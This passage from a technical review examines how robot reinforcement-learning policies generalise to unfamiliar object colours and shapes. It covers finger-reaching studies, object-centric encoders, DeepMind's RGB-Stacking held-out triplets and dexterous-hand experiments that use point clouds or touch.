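Träuble and colleagues tested 960 of the reaching policies on a sphere, running each for 200 episodes per set of colours. When the sphere had the policy's training colours, the mean success score was 95%, and every policy ended within 5 cm of the sphere on average. With colours new only to the policy, more than 98.5% of policies ended within 5 cm on average. With colours new to the encoder as well, almost 70% did, with an average score above 80%.

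In the encoder's images, the cube's position varies over a square 22 cm wide. If the test positions covered the same square, a finger that always went to the middle would end about 8.4 cm from the object's centre on average. A policy therefore needs the camera to meet the 5 cm threshold, but it can do so without touching the object.

The robot can reach a sphere with almost the same motion as a cube in the same place, and the sphere in this test could not roll away. Shape never varied in the encoder's training, so the encoder did not need to represent it. It may have encoded the sphere as a cube in the same position, which is enough for reaching. The result shows that an unfamiliar outline did little to disturb the robot's estimate of position, but it does not show that the policy can adapt its movements to a new shape, as stacking irregular blocks would require. Pushing would have been a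 stricter test because a sphere rolls, but the paper reports no simulated sphere test for pushing.

The colour results are similarly limited. With only one object on the stage, they can show that a new colour disrupts a policy, but not whether the policy can tell colours apart.

### Predicting which policies will generalise

Träuble and colleagues had thousands of policies, enough to study which measurements made before a test predict its result. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

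A policy's reward on its training colours predicted its reward under OOD1 but not under OOD2. The encoder's reconstruction error also failed to predict reward under OOD2. Both measurements use only images like those the encoder was trained on, so they give little information about how it will respond to an unfamiliar colour.

A test of the encoder worked better. It trains a small neural network to predict each physical factor, such as the cube's position, from the encoder's ten numbers. The network learns from images in one set of colours and makes predictions for images in another. The encoder's *generalisation score* is the network's average error across all factors except colour. The test takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a reaching policy, but it requires images with known cube positions.

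The score predicted reward under the matching shift for both OOD1 and OOD2. For reaching with colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation at the end of training was 0.80, or 0.89 for policies trained with the weight penalty. Most of the predictive power came from errors on the cube's position and rotation, which makes sense because the policy receives the joint angles directly and depends on the encoder only for information about the cube.

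The evidence is less clear for OOD1. Among policies with the weight penalty, the correlation disappeared once Träuble and colleagues accounted for how accurately a network could predict the factors without any change of colour. An ordinary accuracy test may therefore be enough when the encoder was trained on the new colours, but under OOD2 the test has to include the shift.

### Why disentangled encoders gave no advantage

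Many researchers expected *disentangled* encoders to generalise best. A disentangled encoder represents each physical factor with its own number, so one number might track the cube's hue and another its left-to-right position. A policy could then handle any new colour by ignoring the hue number.

Dittadi and colleagues had found some support for this idea. Among their encoders trained on image pairs, 29% scored above 99% on a standard measure of disentanglement. Encoders with higher scores also gave more accurate readings of the cube and finger under OOD1. This relationship was strong when decision trees were used to get the readings and mild when small neural networks were used. It was weak for both under OOD2.

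A small example shows why the reader matters. Suppose an encoder has to store only a position $p$ and a hue $h$. A disentangled encoder might return $(p, h)$ and an entangled one $(p+h,\ p-h)$. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it needs many steps to recover $p$ from the entangled pair. A neural network can average the two numbers in a single step,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p+h) + (p-h)\big] = p,$$

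and the hue cancels out. Training on several colours gives the network a reason to find this average, because any leftover hue would cause errors.

Disentanglement did little to help the policies in the finger study, which are neural networks. For reaching, it correlated only weakly with reward under OOD1 and not at all under OOD2. Disentangled encoders also tended to be more *informative*, meaning that a small network could recover the physical factors from their output more accurately, and this explained the weak correlation. Träuble and colleagues predicted each encoder's success from that of similarly informative encoders, then subtracted the prediction from the actual result. The difference was unrelated to disentanglement. Results for pushing were similar.

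They also tried to make the policies take advantage of separate numbers. *L1 regularisation*, the weight penalty mentioned above, adds the absolute size of the weights in the policy's first layer to the quantity that training minimises. This pushes the weights on unhelpful inputs towards zero, so in principle a policy could ignore the hue number entirely. The penalty improved generalisation, especially under OOD1. It barely reduced training reward for reaching but reduced it significantly for pushing. The improvement showed no clear link with disentanglement, so the penalty seems to have helped for some other reason.

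Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped under OOD2. The noise combined fine grain with large, soft blotches that roughly imitated uneven lighting. Dittadi and colleagues had already found that such noise improved readings of the physical factors under OOD2 but had no effect under OOD1. Under OOD1 the encoder receives only familiar colours, so extra robustness helps little.

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related imitation-learning result for changes of camera and lighting. Encoders trained on pairs of images that share the state of the task but differ in viewpoint or other details learned to put stable information in one block of numbers and changing information in another. With a shifted camera, policies pushed a cube to its target in 71.5% of trials when they received only the stable block and in 75.3% when they received both, so hiding the changing block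 gave no benefit. Success with a shifted camera fell sharply when Hua and colleagues removed the part of training that makes the stable block agree across each pair. They did not test new object colours, but the result fits the finger study, because in both it mattered more that useful information survived the shift than that the policy received only that information.

### On the real finger

Träuble and colleagues ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot without further training, testing each on a red cube in two positions. Many scored well. Policies tended to do better if they had coped with new colours in simulation or if their encoders were trained with noise. The best predictor of performance on the real robot was a generalisation score computed on labelled photographs of the real set-up. Dittadi and colleagues had found that encoders trained with noise let a network locate the cube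 in such photographs with an average error below 5% of the cube's range on each axis, or about 1 cm.

In a harder test, Träuble and colleagues chose 50 policies with high scores on the real photographs and gave them green and blue cubes in four positions. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Policies not selected this way would probably do worse.

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), a study of encoders for images of objects moved by a robot arm, found that trained models transferred poorly from simulation to reality. But knowing which models and settings worked well in simulation still helped in choosing models for real images.

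The evidence from the other real-world tests is weaker because the paper reports example episodes and videos instead of success rates. Many policies reached a green sphere, and some pushed cubes of various colours to their goals.

### When the policy has to tell colours apart

The encoder in the finger study compressed a whole scene into ten numbers, which suits a stage with one object. For scenes with several objects, an alternative is an *object-centric* encoder, which gives each object, or each part of the scene, its own short list of numbers. Dittadi's doctoral thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2022), includes the finger study and treats disentangled and object-centric encoders as two ways to capture the structure behind an image. Later RL studies used object-centric encoders in tasks where colour does matter.

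Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, trained a simulated robot arm to push three cubes into an arrangement shown in a goal image. The policy has to match each cube on the table with the cube of the same colour in the goal image. The encoder describes an image as 24 "particles", each with a position, a size and a few numbers for appearance. It trained on cubes in six colours, while the policy trained on red, green and blue only. An episode counted as a success if all three objects ended near their goals:

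| objects on the table | success |
|---|---|
| training cubes | 91.9% |
| star-shaped blocks | 90.2% |
| cubes stretched to 1.5 times their length | 74.3% |
| cubes stretched to twice their length | 40.3% |
| cubes of twice the length and width | 2.6% |
| cubes in colours new to the policy | 37.9% |
| cubes in colours new to policy and encoder | 55.0% |

The sphere result also held for pushing stars. The stars had the same effective radius as the cubes, and the encoder reconstructed them as cubes, which was close enough for the policy to push them correctly. The encoder reconstructed the stretched blocks as several cubes joined together, and success fell as the blocks got larger. Enlarging the blocks changed both how they looked and how they moved, so the drop in success could be due to errors in perception, control or both.

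New colours harmed performance much more here than in the finger study, even though colour does not affect how a cube moves. Making the cubes ten times heavier reduced success by only about four points, to 88.1%. Haramati and colleagues found that the encoder mapped unfamiliar colours to the nearest familiar ones, such as brown to green and orange to yellow. Two cubes could then appear the same colour, or one cube could appear in different colours on the table and in the goal image, perhaps because of shading. In either case, the policy could not tell which cube belonged where. The drop also looks larger because the measure of success is strict. With colours new only to the policy, 73% of individual cubes still reached their goals.

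Surprisingly, colours new to both the encoder and the policy gave a higher score than colours new to the policy alone. Haramati and colleagues suggest that the specific combination of colours mattered more than whether the encoder had been trained on each one. The difference may also be partly chance, since the scores come from three training runs and vary by 10 and 5 points between them.

*An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in two-dimensional scenes without a robot. In one task, an agent had to move to the object whose colour or shape differed from all the others. With an object-centric encoder called SLATE, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on training objects. Success fell to 57% with colours new only to the agent, and was 59% with colours new to both the agent and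 the encoder.

Together with the finger study, these results suggest that the source of failure depends on the task. A new colour causes little trouble when the policy needs only an object's position and the encoder can still locate the object, but a policy that has to compare or match colours can fail even on colours the encoder was trained on.

Better perception alone would not solve the problem. Yoon and colleagues also trained an agent that received the true properties of every object, with each shape given as an index number. When two new shapes replaced the familiar ones, this agent's success rate fell from 94% to 15%, while that of the agent with SLATE fell from 93% to 53% on the same task. An encoder's numbers may preserve some of a new shape's resemblance to familiar ones, which an arbitrary index does not.

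Another agent from Yoon and colleagues learned several small encoders together with its policy. It scored about 59% with familiar shapes and 61% with two new ones. Its performance dropped with new colours, so the researchers suspect that it relied on colour alone. It probably scored about the same with new shapes because its policy never used shape.

### Does a separate list for each object help?

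None of these RL experiments directly compares object-centric and ordinary encoders on a robot with new colours or shapes. Haramati and colleagues could not make the comparison on new colours because their policy with an ordinary image encoder never learned to handle more than one cube. Yoon and colleagues trained a robot finger in CausalWorld to touch a blue cube before any cube of another colour. Their policy with SLATE learned faster and reached a higher success rate than those with two ordinary image encoders, but they tested it only on familiar objects.

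An imitation learning study provides the missing comparison, at least for distractors. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) trained policies on 2,000 demonstrations of a simulated arm pushing a red cube to a target among other objects. They then tested the policies with the same red cube but with the other objects in colours absent from training. Success fell from 88% to 26% with R3M, an ordinary encoder pretrained for robotics, and from 69% to 55% with an object-centric encoder.

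The object-centric encoder had trained on images from the task and R3M had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate lists. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, 2025), which also used imitation learning, likewise reports better generalisation from object-centric encoders, even without pretraining on the task.

More recent RL work has not filled the gap. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) randomly gives each cube one of six colours in every episode so that it can test the policy on larger numbers of cubes without introducing new colours.

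## Stacking blocks whose shapes were kept out of training

New shapes barely hurt a robot's performance when it only had to reach a sphere or push a star-shaped block, because the movements stayed almost the same. They make stacking harder, because a block's shape affects where the gripper can hold it and how well it supports another block. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, designed DeepMind's RGB-Stacking benchmark around this difficulty.

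A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper works over a basket that holds a red, a green and a blue block. It has 20 seconds to put the red block on the blue one, with the green block in the way. On the real robot, the attempt succeeds if the gripper ends up open and the red block's centre is at least 2.5 cm above the blue block's centre and within 3 cm of it horizontally.

### A family of blocks made from one cube

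Every block is a deformed cube. Lee and colleagues defined four axes of deformation, each of which causes different problems:

| axis | change to the cube | effect on grasping and stacking |
|---|---|---|
| polygon | the square cross-section becomes a regular polygon | the block rolls more easily |
| trapezoid | the square becomes a trapezoid | two sides are no longer parallel, so the grip must be precise |
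| parallelogram | the block leans to one side | it is as easy to grip as a cube, but its support is off-centre |
| rectangle | one dimension is stretched | some sides are too far apart for the gripper |

For each axis and for pairs of axes, the researchers took eight evenly spaced shapes between the cube and the most deformed version. After removing duplicates and blocks too wide to grasp, they used the 103 shapes with two deformations for training and held out the 40 with one deformation, along with the plain cube.

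This split is closer to holding out a combination than holding out a value. Training includes slanted sides and stretched sides, but always together with a second deformation. The test blocks are only slanted or only stretched, so they are in a sense simpler than the training blocks.

The final test uses five fixed sets of three blocks, called triplets:

| triplet | main difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | the red block slips if the fingers close on its slanted sides, and the blue block can roll |
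| 2 | the blue block may have a sloping face on top, so the robot has to tip it over using the red block |
| 3 | a long red block has to balance on a slanted blue one |
| 4 | both blocks are rectangular and only need to be centred |
| 5 | the red block is nearly a cylinder and rolls off easily |

Three of the fifteen test blocks are plain cubes, so the test covers at most 13 different shapes.

### Colour marks the role

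The red object always goes on top of the blue one, and the green object is always the distractor. Lee and colleagues varied the colours in simulation to prepare the policy for real cameras, but kept red within 35° of pure red on the colour wheel, green between 95° and 165°, and blue between 200° and 270°.

Each block's colour therefore identified its role in training and in every test. In the finger study, by contrast, colours varied but did not affect the task. RGB-Stacking cannot show how a policy would respond to a yellow block, because yellow has no role in the task.

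When the test shapes are held out, the policy can identify each block's role only by its colour, because any training shape can appear in any of the three colours. This allows $103^3 = 1{,}092{,}727$ triplets. A policy trained only on the five test triplets could also use shape, because most of those shapes always come in the same colour. For example, it could learn to put the long block on top without using its red colour. Lee and colleagues kept the colours fixed in all their experiments, so their results cannot show which feature such a policy uses.

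### An expert, a student and a second round of practice

Learning to stack from camera images by trial and error would have taken too long on real robots, so Lee and colleagues split the training into three stages.

The first stage trains an expert by RL in simulation. The expert receives the exact position and orientation of every block, along with numbers $y$ that describe each block's deformations. Its reward follows five steps: grasping the red block, lifting it, holding it over the blue one, stacking it and moving the gripper away. With the steps numbered from 0 to 4, the reward is

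$$r = \frac{k + R_k}{5},$$

where $k$ is the furthest step under way and $R_k$, between 0 and 1, measures progress on that step.

The algorithm, *maximum a posteriori policy optimisation* (MPO), trains a *critic* $Q(s,a,y)$, which estimates how much reward will follow from action $a$ in state $s$. It then shifts the policy towards

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s,y)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a,y)/\alpha\big).$$

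Actions with high critic values become more likely, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the shift sharper. A limit on the size of each update keeps learning stable. The expert, which received the exact state, learned about ten times faster than a policy trained on images.

A real robot has no access to this exact state, so the second stage trains a vision policy to imitate the expert. The vision policy receives two camera images and readings from the arm, but not the block positions or shape numbers. It controls the simulated robot, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the vision policy reaches. These actions correct the vision policy's own mistakes, which would rarely appear in recordings of the expert. Throughout this stage, the simulator varies textures, lighting, camera positions and friction so that the policy can transfer to a real robot.

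In the third stage, a vision policy runs on real robots and the team records its attempts. A new policy then learns from the recordings by *offline RL*, meaning RL on a fixed set of data with no further practice during training. The method, critic-regularised regression (CRR), maximises

$$\sum_{(o,a)} \exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\alpha\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid o),$$

where $o$ is what the robot observed, $a$ is the action it took, and $A(o,a)$ is how much better the critic rates that action than the new policy's average choice. This resembles imitation, except that good actions count for more. An action with $A = \alpha$ gets about 2.7 times the weight of an average one, and an action with $A = -\alpha$ gets about 0.37 times.

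### The student does better than its expert

Before moving to real robots, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the new shapes in simulation:

| policy, trained without the test shapes | training shapes | test triplets | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert with exact state | 68.8% | 47.8% | 21.0 pp |
| vision policy, corrected by the expert | 64.7% | 56.0% | 8.7 pp |
| vision policy, cloned from the expert's own attempts | 49.4% | 41.2% | 8.2 pp |

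The vision policy learned to stack entirely from the expert, yet it stacked the test blocks more reliably than the expert did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the shape numbers. Every training block had two deformations, so a block with only one gives the expert numbers unlike any it was trained on. A camera image of the same block still shows edges and faces that resemble those of the training blocks. The expert's weakness also had little effect on the vision policy, because the expert guided it only on training blocks, where the shape numbers were within the range the expert had been trained on.

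The explanation fits the result of Yoon and colleagues, whose agent coped worse with new shapes when it received each shape as an index number than when it worked from images. But the stacking experiments do not test it directly. Lee and colleagues trained experts without shape numbers but report scores only for those experts' students. The students scored 53.7% on the test triplets in simulation, slightly below the usual 56.0%. Removing the numbers therefore didn't help the students, but it is unknown whether it helped the experts.

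On real robots, students of experts without shape numbers averaged 41.1%, compared with 51.9% for the usual method. Students of one such expert averaged about 31%, while students of the other averaged about 52%. With only two such experts, chance in training could account for much of the difference, so the lower average is weak evidence that an expert should know the shapes.

The test blocks might also be harder to stack than the training blocks. As a rough check, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that follows a fixed pick-and-place routine and ignores the blocks' shapes and orientations. In simulation it succeeded about 45% of the time on one set and 43% on the other. The paper's main table and appendix differ on which set had which rate, but the two sets were about equally hard for this program.

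### Where the new shapes hurt

Lee and colleagues then ran the vision policies on real robots without further training. As a comparison, they trained other vision policies on the five test triplets themselves. Each figure for a learned policy averages four training runs, with about 200 attempts per triplet in each run:

| policy | triplet 1 | triplet 2 | triplet 3 | triplet 4 | triplet 5 | average |
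|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the test blocks | 72.8% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 85.1% | 71.9% | 67.9% |
| test shapes held out | 25.0% | 39.6% | 36.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 51.9% |
| hand-written program | 36.3% | 23.0% | 34.4% | 84.9% | 77.6% | 51.2% |

The success rate fell by an average of 16 percentage points when the shapes were held out of training, but by almost 48 points on triplet 1 and not at all on triplet 4. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary picking and placing is sometimes enough for triplets 4 and 5, while the first three need specialised strategies. A policy that has learned to grip, carry and release can stack two unfamiliar rectangular blocks, but it has more trouble with a red block that slips unless the gripper first turns to the right angle.

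Triplets 1 to 3 are harder in general. Four people who controlled the simulated arm with game pads succeeded about 36% of the time on each of them, compared with 59% and 66% on the other two. But difficulty alone can't explain the 25% success rate on triplet 1, since policies trained on it reached 73%.

Triplet 2 fits the pattern less well. It requires the most unusual strategy, using one block as a tool to tip over another, yet the policies trained without it lost only 9 points. This is probably because the policies trained on triplet 2 had not mastered the strategy either, and succeeded less than half the time.

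On triplet 4, the four runs trained without the test shapes scored 89% to 93%, while the four runs trained on the test blocks scored 82% to 87%. The same advantage appears in simulation. Training on a million different triplets may teach ordinary stacking better than training on just the five test triplets.

The comparison is flawed because the policies trained on the test blocks learned from five experts, each a specialist in one triplet, while the held-out policies learned from a single expert that had to handle every training shape. Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from having to handle many shapes rather than from not having seen the test shapes. A policy trained on the 103 shapes plus the test shapes would have separated the two effects.

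The average also depends heavily on the choice of triplets. It would have shown no loss if all five had been like the fourth, and a very large loss if all five had been like the first.

### Equal in training, unequal on new blocks

In simulation, the four held-out runs scored between 64% and 66% on the training shapes. On triplet 1, the two students of one expert scored 38% and 35%, and the two students of the other scored 16% and 13%. The training scores would not have predicted which expert's students did better on that triplet. On real robots, most of the difference disappeared, and all four runs scored between 20% and 30%.

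The choice of network also made a clear difference only when the test shapes were held out of training. The vision policy included a Transformer, a component that lets it use information from recent time steps. On real robots, policies trained on the test blocks averaged 69.3% success without the Transformer and 67.9% with it. When the test shapes were held out, removing the Transformer lowered average success from 51.9% to 45.4%. The largest drop was on triplet 3, the balancing task, where success fell from 36.5% to 19%.

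### What offline RL added

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues collected 38,446 real attempts with training blocks only. Collection was slow, so they used an earlier, weaker vision policy, which averaged 32.6% on the test triplets. Offline RL on its recordings produced a policy that averaged 55.6%, compared with 49.0% from cloning only the successful attempts.

| policy after offline RL | triplet 1 | triplet 2 | triplet 3 | triplet 4 | triplet 5 | average |
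|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the test blocks | 87.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| test shapes held out | 31.3% | 41.3% | 42.0% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 55.6% |

The new policy outperformed the policy that collected the data by 23 points, but the best simulation-trained policy by less than 4. Most of the smaller gain came from triplet 5, where success rose from 67% to 82%. The simulation-trained policies had succeeded about 90% of the time on triplet 5 in simulation, so their trouble on the real robot came mainly from the move to reality. Training on real-robot data seems to have recovered some of that loss. On triplet 1, the simulation-trained policies had scored about 25% both in simulation and on the real robot, and offline RL raised success only to 31%.

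Training on the test blocks helped much more with the difficult triplets, and the gap between the two settings widened from 16 points to 26. But the amount of data also differed. The policy trained on the test blocks learned from 85,213 attempts, recorded by a policy that already succeeded about 70% of the time. DeepMind's *Stacking our way to more general robots* (2021) describes closing the gap as an open challenge.

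### Later scores, with and without the test blocks

Later papers report much higher scores on the same five triplets, but the highest come from policies that trained on them. The held-out scores have barely moved:

| policy | test blocks in training? | average on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| offline RL, 2021 | no | 55.6% |
| Gato, 2022 | no | 50.2% |
| newer simulation-trained policy, 2022 | no | 57.6% |
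| offline RL, 2021 | yes | 81.6% |
| RoboCat, 2023 | yes | 80% |
| CHEF, 2023 | yes | 96% |

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single network trained by imitation to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real arm. Its success rate on the held-out shapes was 50.2%, about level with the 49.0% that Lee and colleagues got by cloning successful attempts. Wizwand's leaderboard for the held-out test, *Robot Stacking on RGB Stacking Skill Generalization Real Robot (test)*, lists only these two results and omits the better one from offline RL.

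The highest held-out score in the table, an average of 57.6%, comes from a newer policy trained in simulation without the test shapes. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2022) used it only as a teacher, as a starting point for other experiments. On real robots, it scored 39.9%, 36.6%, 39.5%, 88.4% and 83.4% on the five triplets. The paper also notes that the policy's behaviour lacked variety, which supports the idea that missing strategies limited it on the first three triplets.

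The follow-up then measured how much practice a robot needs to learn a difficult triplet. For each triplet, the teacher made 25,000 attempts and a new policy made another 10,000 while it learned. One robot needs almost a day for 1,000 attempts, so each triplet took roughly five weeks of robot time. Success on triplet 1 rose from 39.9% to 81.5% with the best method for that triplet. Triplet 2 improved less, to 60.5% at best. These results show that the robot and its cameras were capable of far more than the held-out policy achieved, although they no longer measure zero-shot generalisation.

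CHEF sets the upper limit higher still. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, trained it entirely on about 400,000 real attempts with the five test triplets, and it scored at least 95% on each. Force sensors helped the robot nudge the blue block of triplet 2 onto another side without pressing too hard. In one comparison on that triplet, adding them raised success from 43% to 78%. The 2021 policies did not use force readings, so unfamiliar shapes explain only part of the gap between 57.6% and 96%.

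*Replay across Experiments* (2023) likewise trains and tests on the same five triplets. RoboCat, an imitation-trained policy from Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), also had the test blocks in its training data. They also trained a limited version that had never stacked triplet 5 with the simulated Sawyer arm. It managed the task zero-shot, but it had already been trained with the same blocks on another arm, the Panda, so the experiment tested transfer between robots more than generalisation to new shapes.

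### Blue on green

The limited version of RoboCat was also tested on colour, which the original benchmark does not test. Its training included blue and green blocks but not the task of stacking blue on green. The policy receives its instructions as a *goal image*, a picture of the finished stack, so in principle it could identify which block belonged on top.

The policy succeeded in 0% of zero-shot attempts on a real Sawyer arm. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of the new task, it reached 88%, compared with 60% for Gato on the same demonstrations. The arm could evidently perform the movements, so the zero-shot failure suggests that the policy had learned fixed roles for the colours instead of using the goal image to determine them.

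In simulation, the policy could stack blue on green zero-shot with the Panda arm but not with the Sawyer. One possible reason is that its Panda training included towers and pyramids as well as simple stacks, so colours may have had more varied roles. Bousmalis and colleagues did not test this explanation. RoboCat also learned by imitation, so the experiment cannot show whether an RL policy would fail in the same way.

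## Robot hands and arms that receive geometry instead of colour images

In RGB-Stacking, the policy used colour to identify which block went on top. Other researchers study shape by removing colour from the policy's input. The policy may receive a *point cloud* (the positions of points on the object's surface), the distances from the robot's fingers to the surface, the dimensions of a box around the object, or readings from touch sensors. A red mug and a blue mug of the same make produce the same input. If the policy handles one object and fails on another, the cause must be shape, size, a physical property such as weight or friction, or, on a real robot, sensor error.

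### One policy for 114 objects

*Generalization in Dexterous Manipulation via Geometry-Aware Multi-Task Learning* (Huang, Mordatch and colleagues, 2021) trains a simulated human-like hand with 24 joints to turn an object in its palm to a given orientation without dropping it. At each time step, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the object is within 0.1 radians (about 6°) of the goal orientation, and 0 otherwise.

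The study uses 114 everyday objects, scaled to fit the palm. Huang and colleagues first trained a separate *specialist* policy for each object. They then used the specialists' success rates to split the objects into a training set of 85 and a held-out set of 29 with similar average difficulty, so that harder objects would not distort the generalisation gap.

The encoder receives two copies of the object's point cloud, one in the current orientation and one in the goal orientation. It is a small PointNet, a type of network whose output does not depend on the order of the points. Before any RL, it learns to identify the training object and to predict the rotation $R$ between the two copies. Training minimises

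$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha \cdot 2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat R - R\rVert_F}{2\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong identifications, $\hat R$ is the predicted rotation and $\alpha$ is a weight. The second term is simply the angle between the predicted and true rotations, because two rotations that differ by an angle $\theta$ satisfy $\lVert \hat R - R\rVert_F = 2\sqrt2\,\sin(\theta/2)$.

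Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained one policy on all 85 objects. The policy receives the encoder's 512 output numbers along with the state of the hand and the object's position, orientation and velocity. In another version, the encoder kept learning during RL:

| encoder during RL | training objects | held-out objects | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | 71.9% | 68.8% | 3.1 pp |
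| still learning | 61.6% | 59.8% | 1.8 pp |

With 425 test episodes on training objects and 145 on held-out ones, neither gap is distinguishable from zero. Freezing the encoder had a much larger effect. When the encoder kept learning during RL, the policy did no better than one with no shape information, possibly because noisy signals early in RL damaged what the encoder had already learned.

The policy with no shape information matched the specialists' average on the training objects after 200 million steps of practice, compared with 3.4 billion for the specialists together. The policy with the frozen encoder beat the specialists on average on the 29 held-out objects, even though only the specialists had trained on them.

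That comparison somewhat favours the general policy, because the specialists had no encoder. When Huang and colleagues trained a door-knob specialist with the frozen encoder, which had not been trained on the door knob, its success rate rose from 65% to 84%. A policy for one object does not need to identify its shape, so the encoder must help in another way, perhaps by making the remaining rotation easier to work out. Some of the general policy's advantage therefore comes from better input rather than practice with many objects.

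The encoder helped most on irregular objects and least on medium-sized round ones. To turn a long bleach bottle by 180°, the policy with the encoder gripped it with the little finger and moved the thumb out of the way. The policy without shape information made no progress.

### Hands that work without shape information

Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021), in *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, found that policies without shape information could turn many unfamiliar objects, although they had expected inferring shape to be the main difficulty. With the simulated hand facing upwards, the policies succeeded about 96% of the time on a training set of over 2,000 varied shapes and 80% on a set of household objects. The policies learned to throw the object into the air with a spin and catch it when it reached the right orientation, a strategy that depends little on shape.

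The two studies are compatible because a single strategy can work for most objects, so average success can be high even if the policy nearly always fails on a few irregular ones. *DexReMoE* (Wan, Liu and Dong, 2025) also measured the worst case, using a simulated hand that faces downwards and can easily drop the object. It combined policies trained on different complex shapes and supplied the object's category as an extra input. Over 150 objects, the hand averaged 19.5 successful turns in a row. On the worst object the figure was 6.05, compared with 0.69 for the baseline. On a real downward-facing hand with a depth camera, the RL controller in *Visual Dexterity* (2022) dropped an unfamiliar duck-shaped object in 56% of trials.

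Touch alone can be enough for a simpler task. *ArrayBot* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a table of 256 pillars that move up and down to slide or roll an object to a target position. Each pillar has a pressure sensor, whose reading the system reduces to contact or no contact. The policy receives the object's position, estimated from these contacts, but no description of its shape. Xue and colleagues trained it by RL on 128 simulated shapes and tested it on 49 others. It did well on most shapes that are easy to grasp, even complex ones, but badly on very flat and concave ones.

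On the real table, without further training, the policy succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts with five unfamiliar objects, compared with 27 for a hand-written program. It did worst with a cube, succeeding in 5 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 for a melon. A cube is among the easiest shapes for a two-fingered gripper to hold, so these results reflect the robot as much as the shapes.

### Policies trained only on boxes

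A flat box on a table can be too wide to grip from above, and the table blocks a grip from the side. Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy that pushes such a box against a wall, tips it up and then grasps it. The policy receives the object's position and orientation, not its shape. For an object that isn't a box, both come from a bounding box fitted to a scan.

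The policy trained only on simulated boxes. On a real arm, it succeeded in 78 of 100 attempts across ten test cases, including 24 of 30 attempts in the three cases that used a bottle or a round container. Treating everything as a box was evidently good enough for these objects, although Zhou and Held note that the policy can fail when an object's shape makes it move very differently from a box.

*Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Non-Prehensile Manipulation* (Wang, Chang and Liu, 2023) also trains only on boxes, but its policy receives a point cloud of the object, fingers, table and wall. In simulation, the policy succeeded most often on the most box-like test objects. It succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time on objects whose curved surfaces rested on the table or wall. A point cloud can represent a curved surface, but training on boxes doesn't cover how a curved object rolls or slips.

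The gripper had trouble flipping an object with an off-centre weight at the default friction coefficient of 0.5. When Wang and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.7 in an additional test on one object, success rose by an average of 60% (apparently percentage points). The shape and the policy were the same, so misreading the shape can't explain all the earlier failures. The higher friction was also outside the training range of 0.3 to 0.5, which shows that an out-of-distribution change can make a task easier.

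In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the point cloud with a list of the object's position, orientation and box dimensions. The policy was training on boxes, which such a list describes exactly, but it never completed the task when it had to grip the side away from the wall. The point cloud must therefore have helped for a reason other than extra detail about the object. Wang and colleagues suggest that it makes the spatial relationship between the gripper, object and surroundings easier for the policy to use.

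On a real arm, the policy gripped the side nearer the wall in 38 of 40 attempts and the far side in 27 of 40. With a round metal box, an unfamiliar shape, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on the near side and 5 of 10 on the far side. The box was therefore nearly as easy to grip as the other shapes on the near side and somewhat harder on the far side, though ten attempts per side are too few to be sure.

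### From boxes and cylinders to a power drill

In *UniCross*, Zhang, Ferchow and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, carry it, rotate it in the fingers and slide it along the fingers. They first trained ten experts by RL, each for one skill or direction of movement, and then trained a single policy to imitate them, much as Lee and colleagues had done for stacking.

The input includes the contact forces and, for each part of each finger, the direction and distance to the nearest point on the object. Training used 400 boxes and cylinders. The tests covered new boxes and cylinders, then spheres and prisms, then household objects:

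| test objects | grasp | carry | rotate | slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new boxes and cylinders | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| spheres and prisms | 96.5% | 97.1% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| household objects | 81.9% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

The small drop on spheres and prisms is less surprising because, to a finger that receives only the nearest point, a six-sided prism resembles a box in some places and a cylinder in others. Success at rotating a power drill, whose handle and body stick out in different directions, was only 6.0%. Success at sliding a clamp reached 41.5%.

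The household objects differed from the training objects in size as well as shape. Zhang and colleagues rescaled them, but many were still outside the range of sizes used in training. Some were much shorter than the long objects used to practise sliding, so the hand soon reached the end of them. A drill-shaped object with every dimension in the training range would have better isolated the effect of shape.

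Copying the experts reduced performance only slightly on new boxes and cylinders, where the single policy scored within 1.3 percentage points of them on every skill. Zhang and colleagues do not report the experts' scores on the other objects, so it is unknown whether the weakness on the drill came from RL or from the imitation stage.

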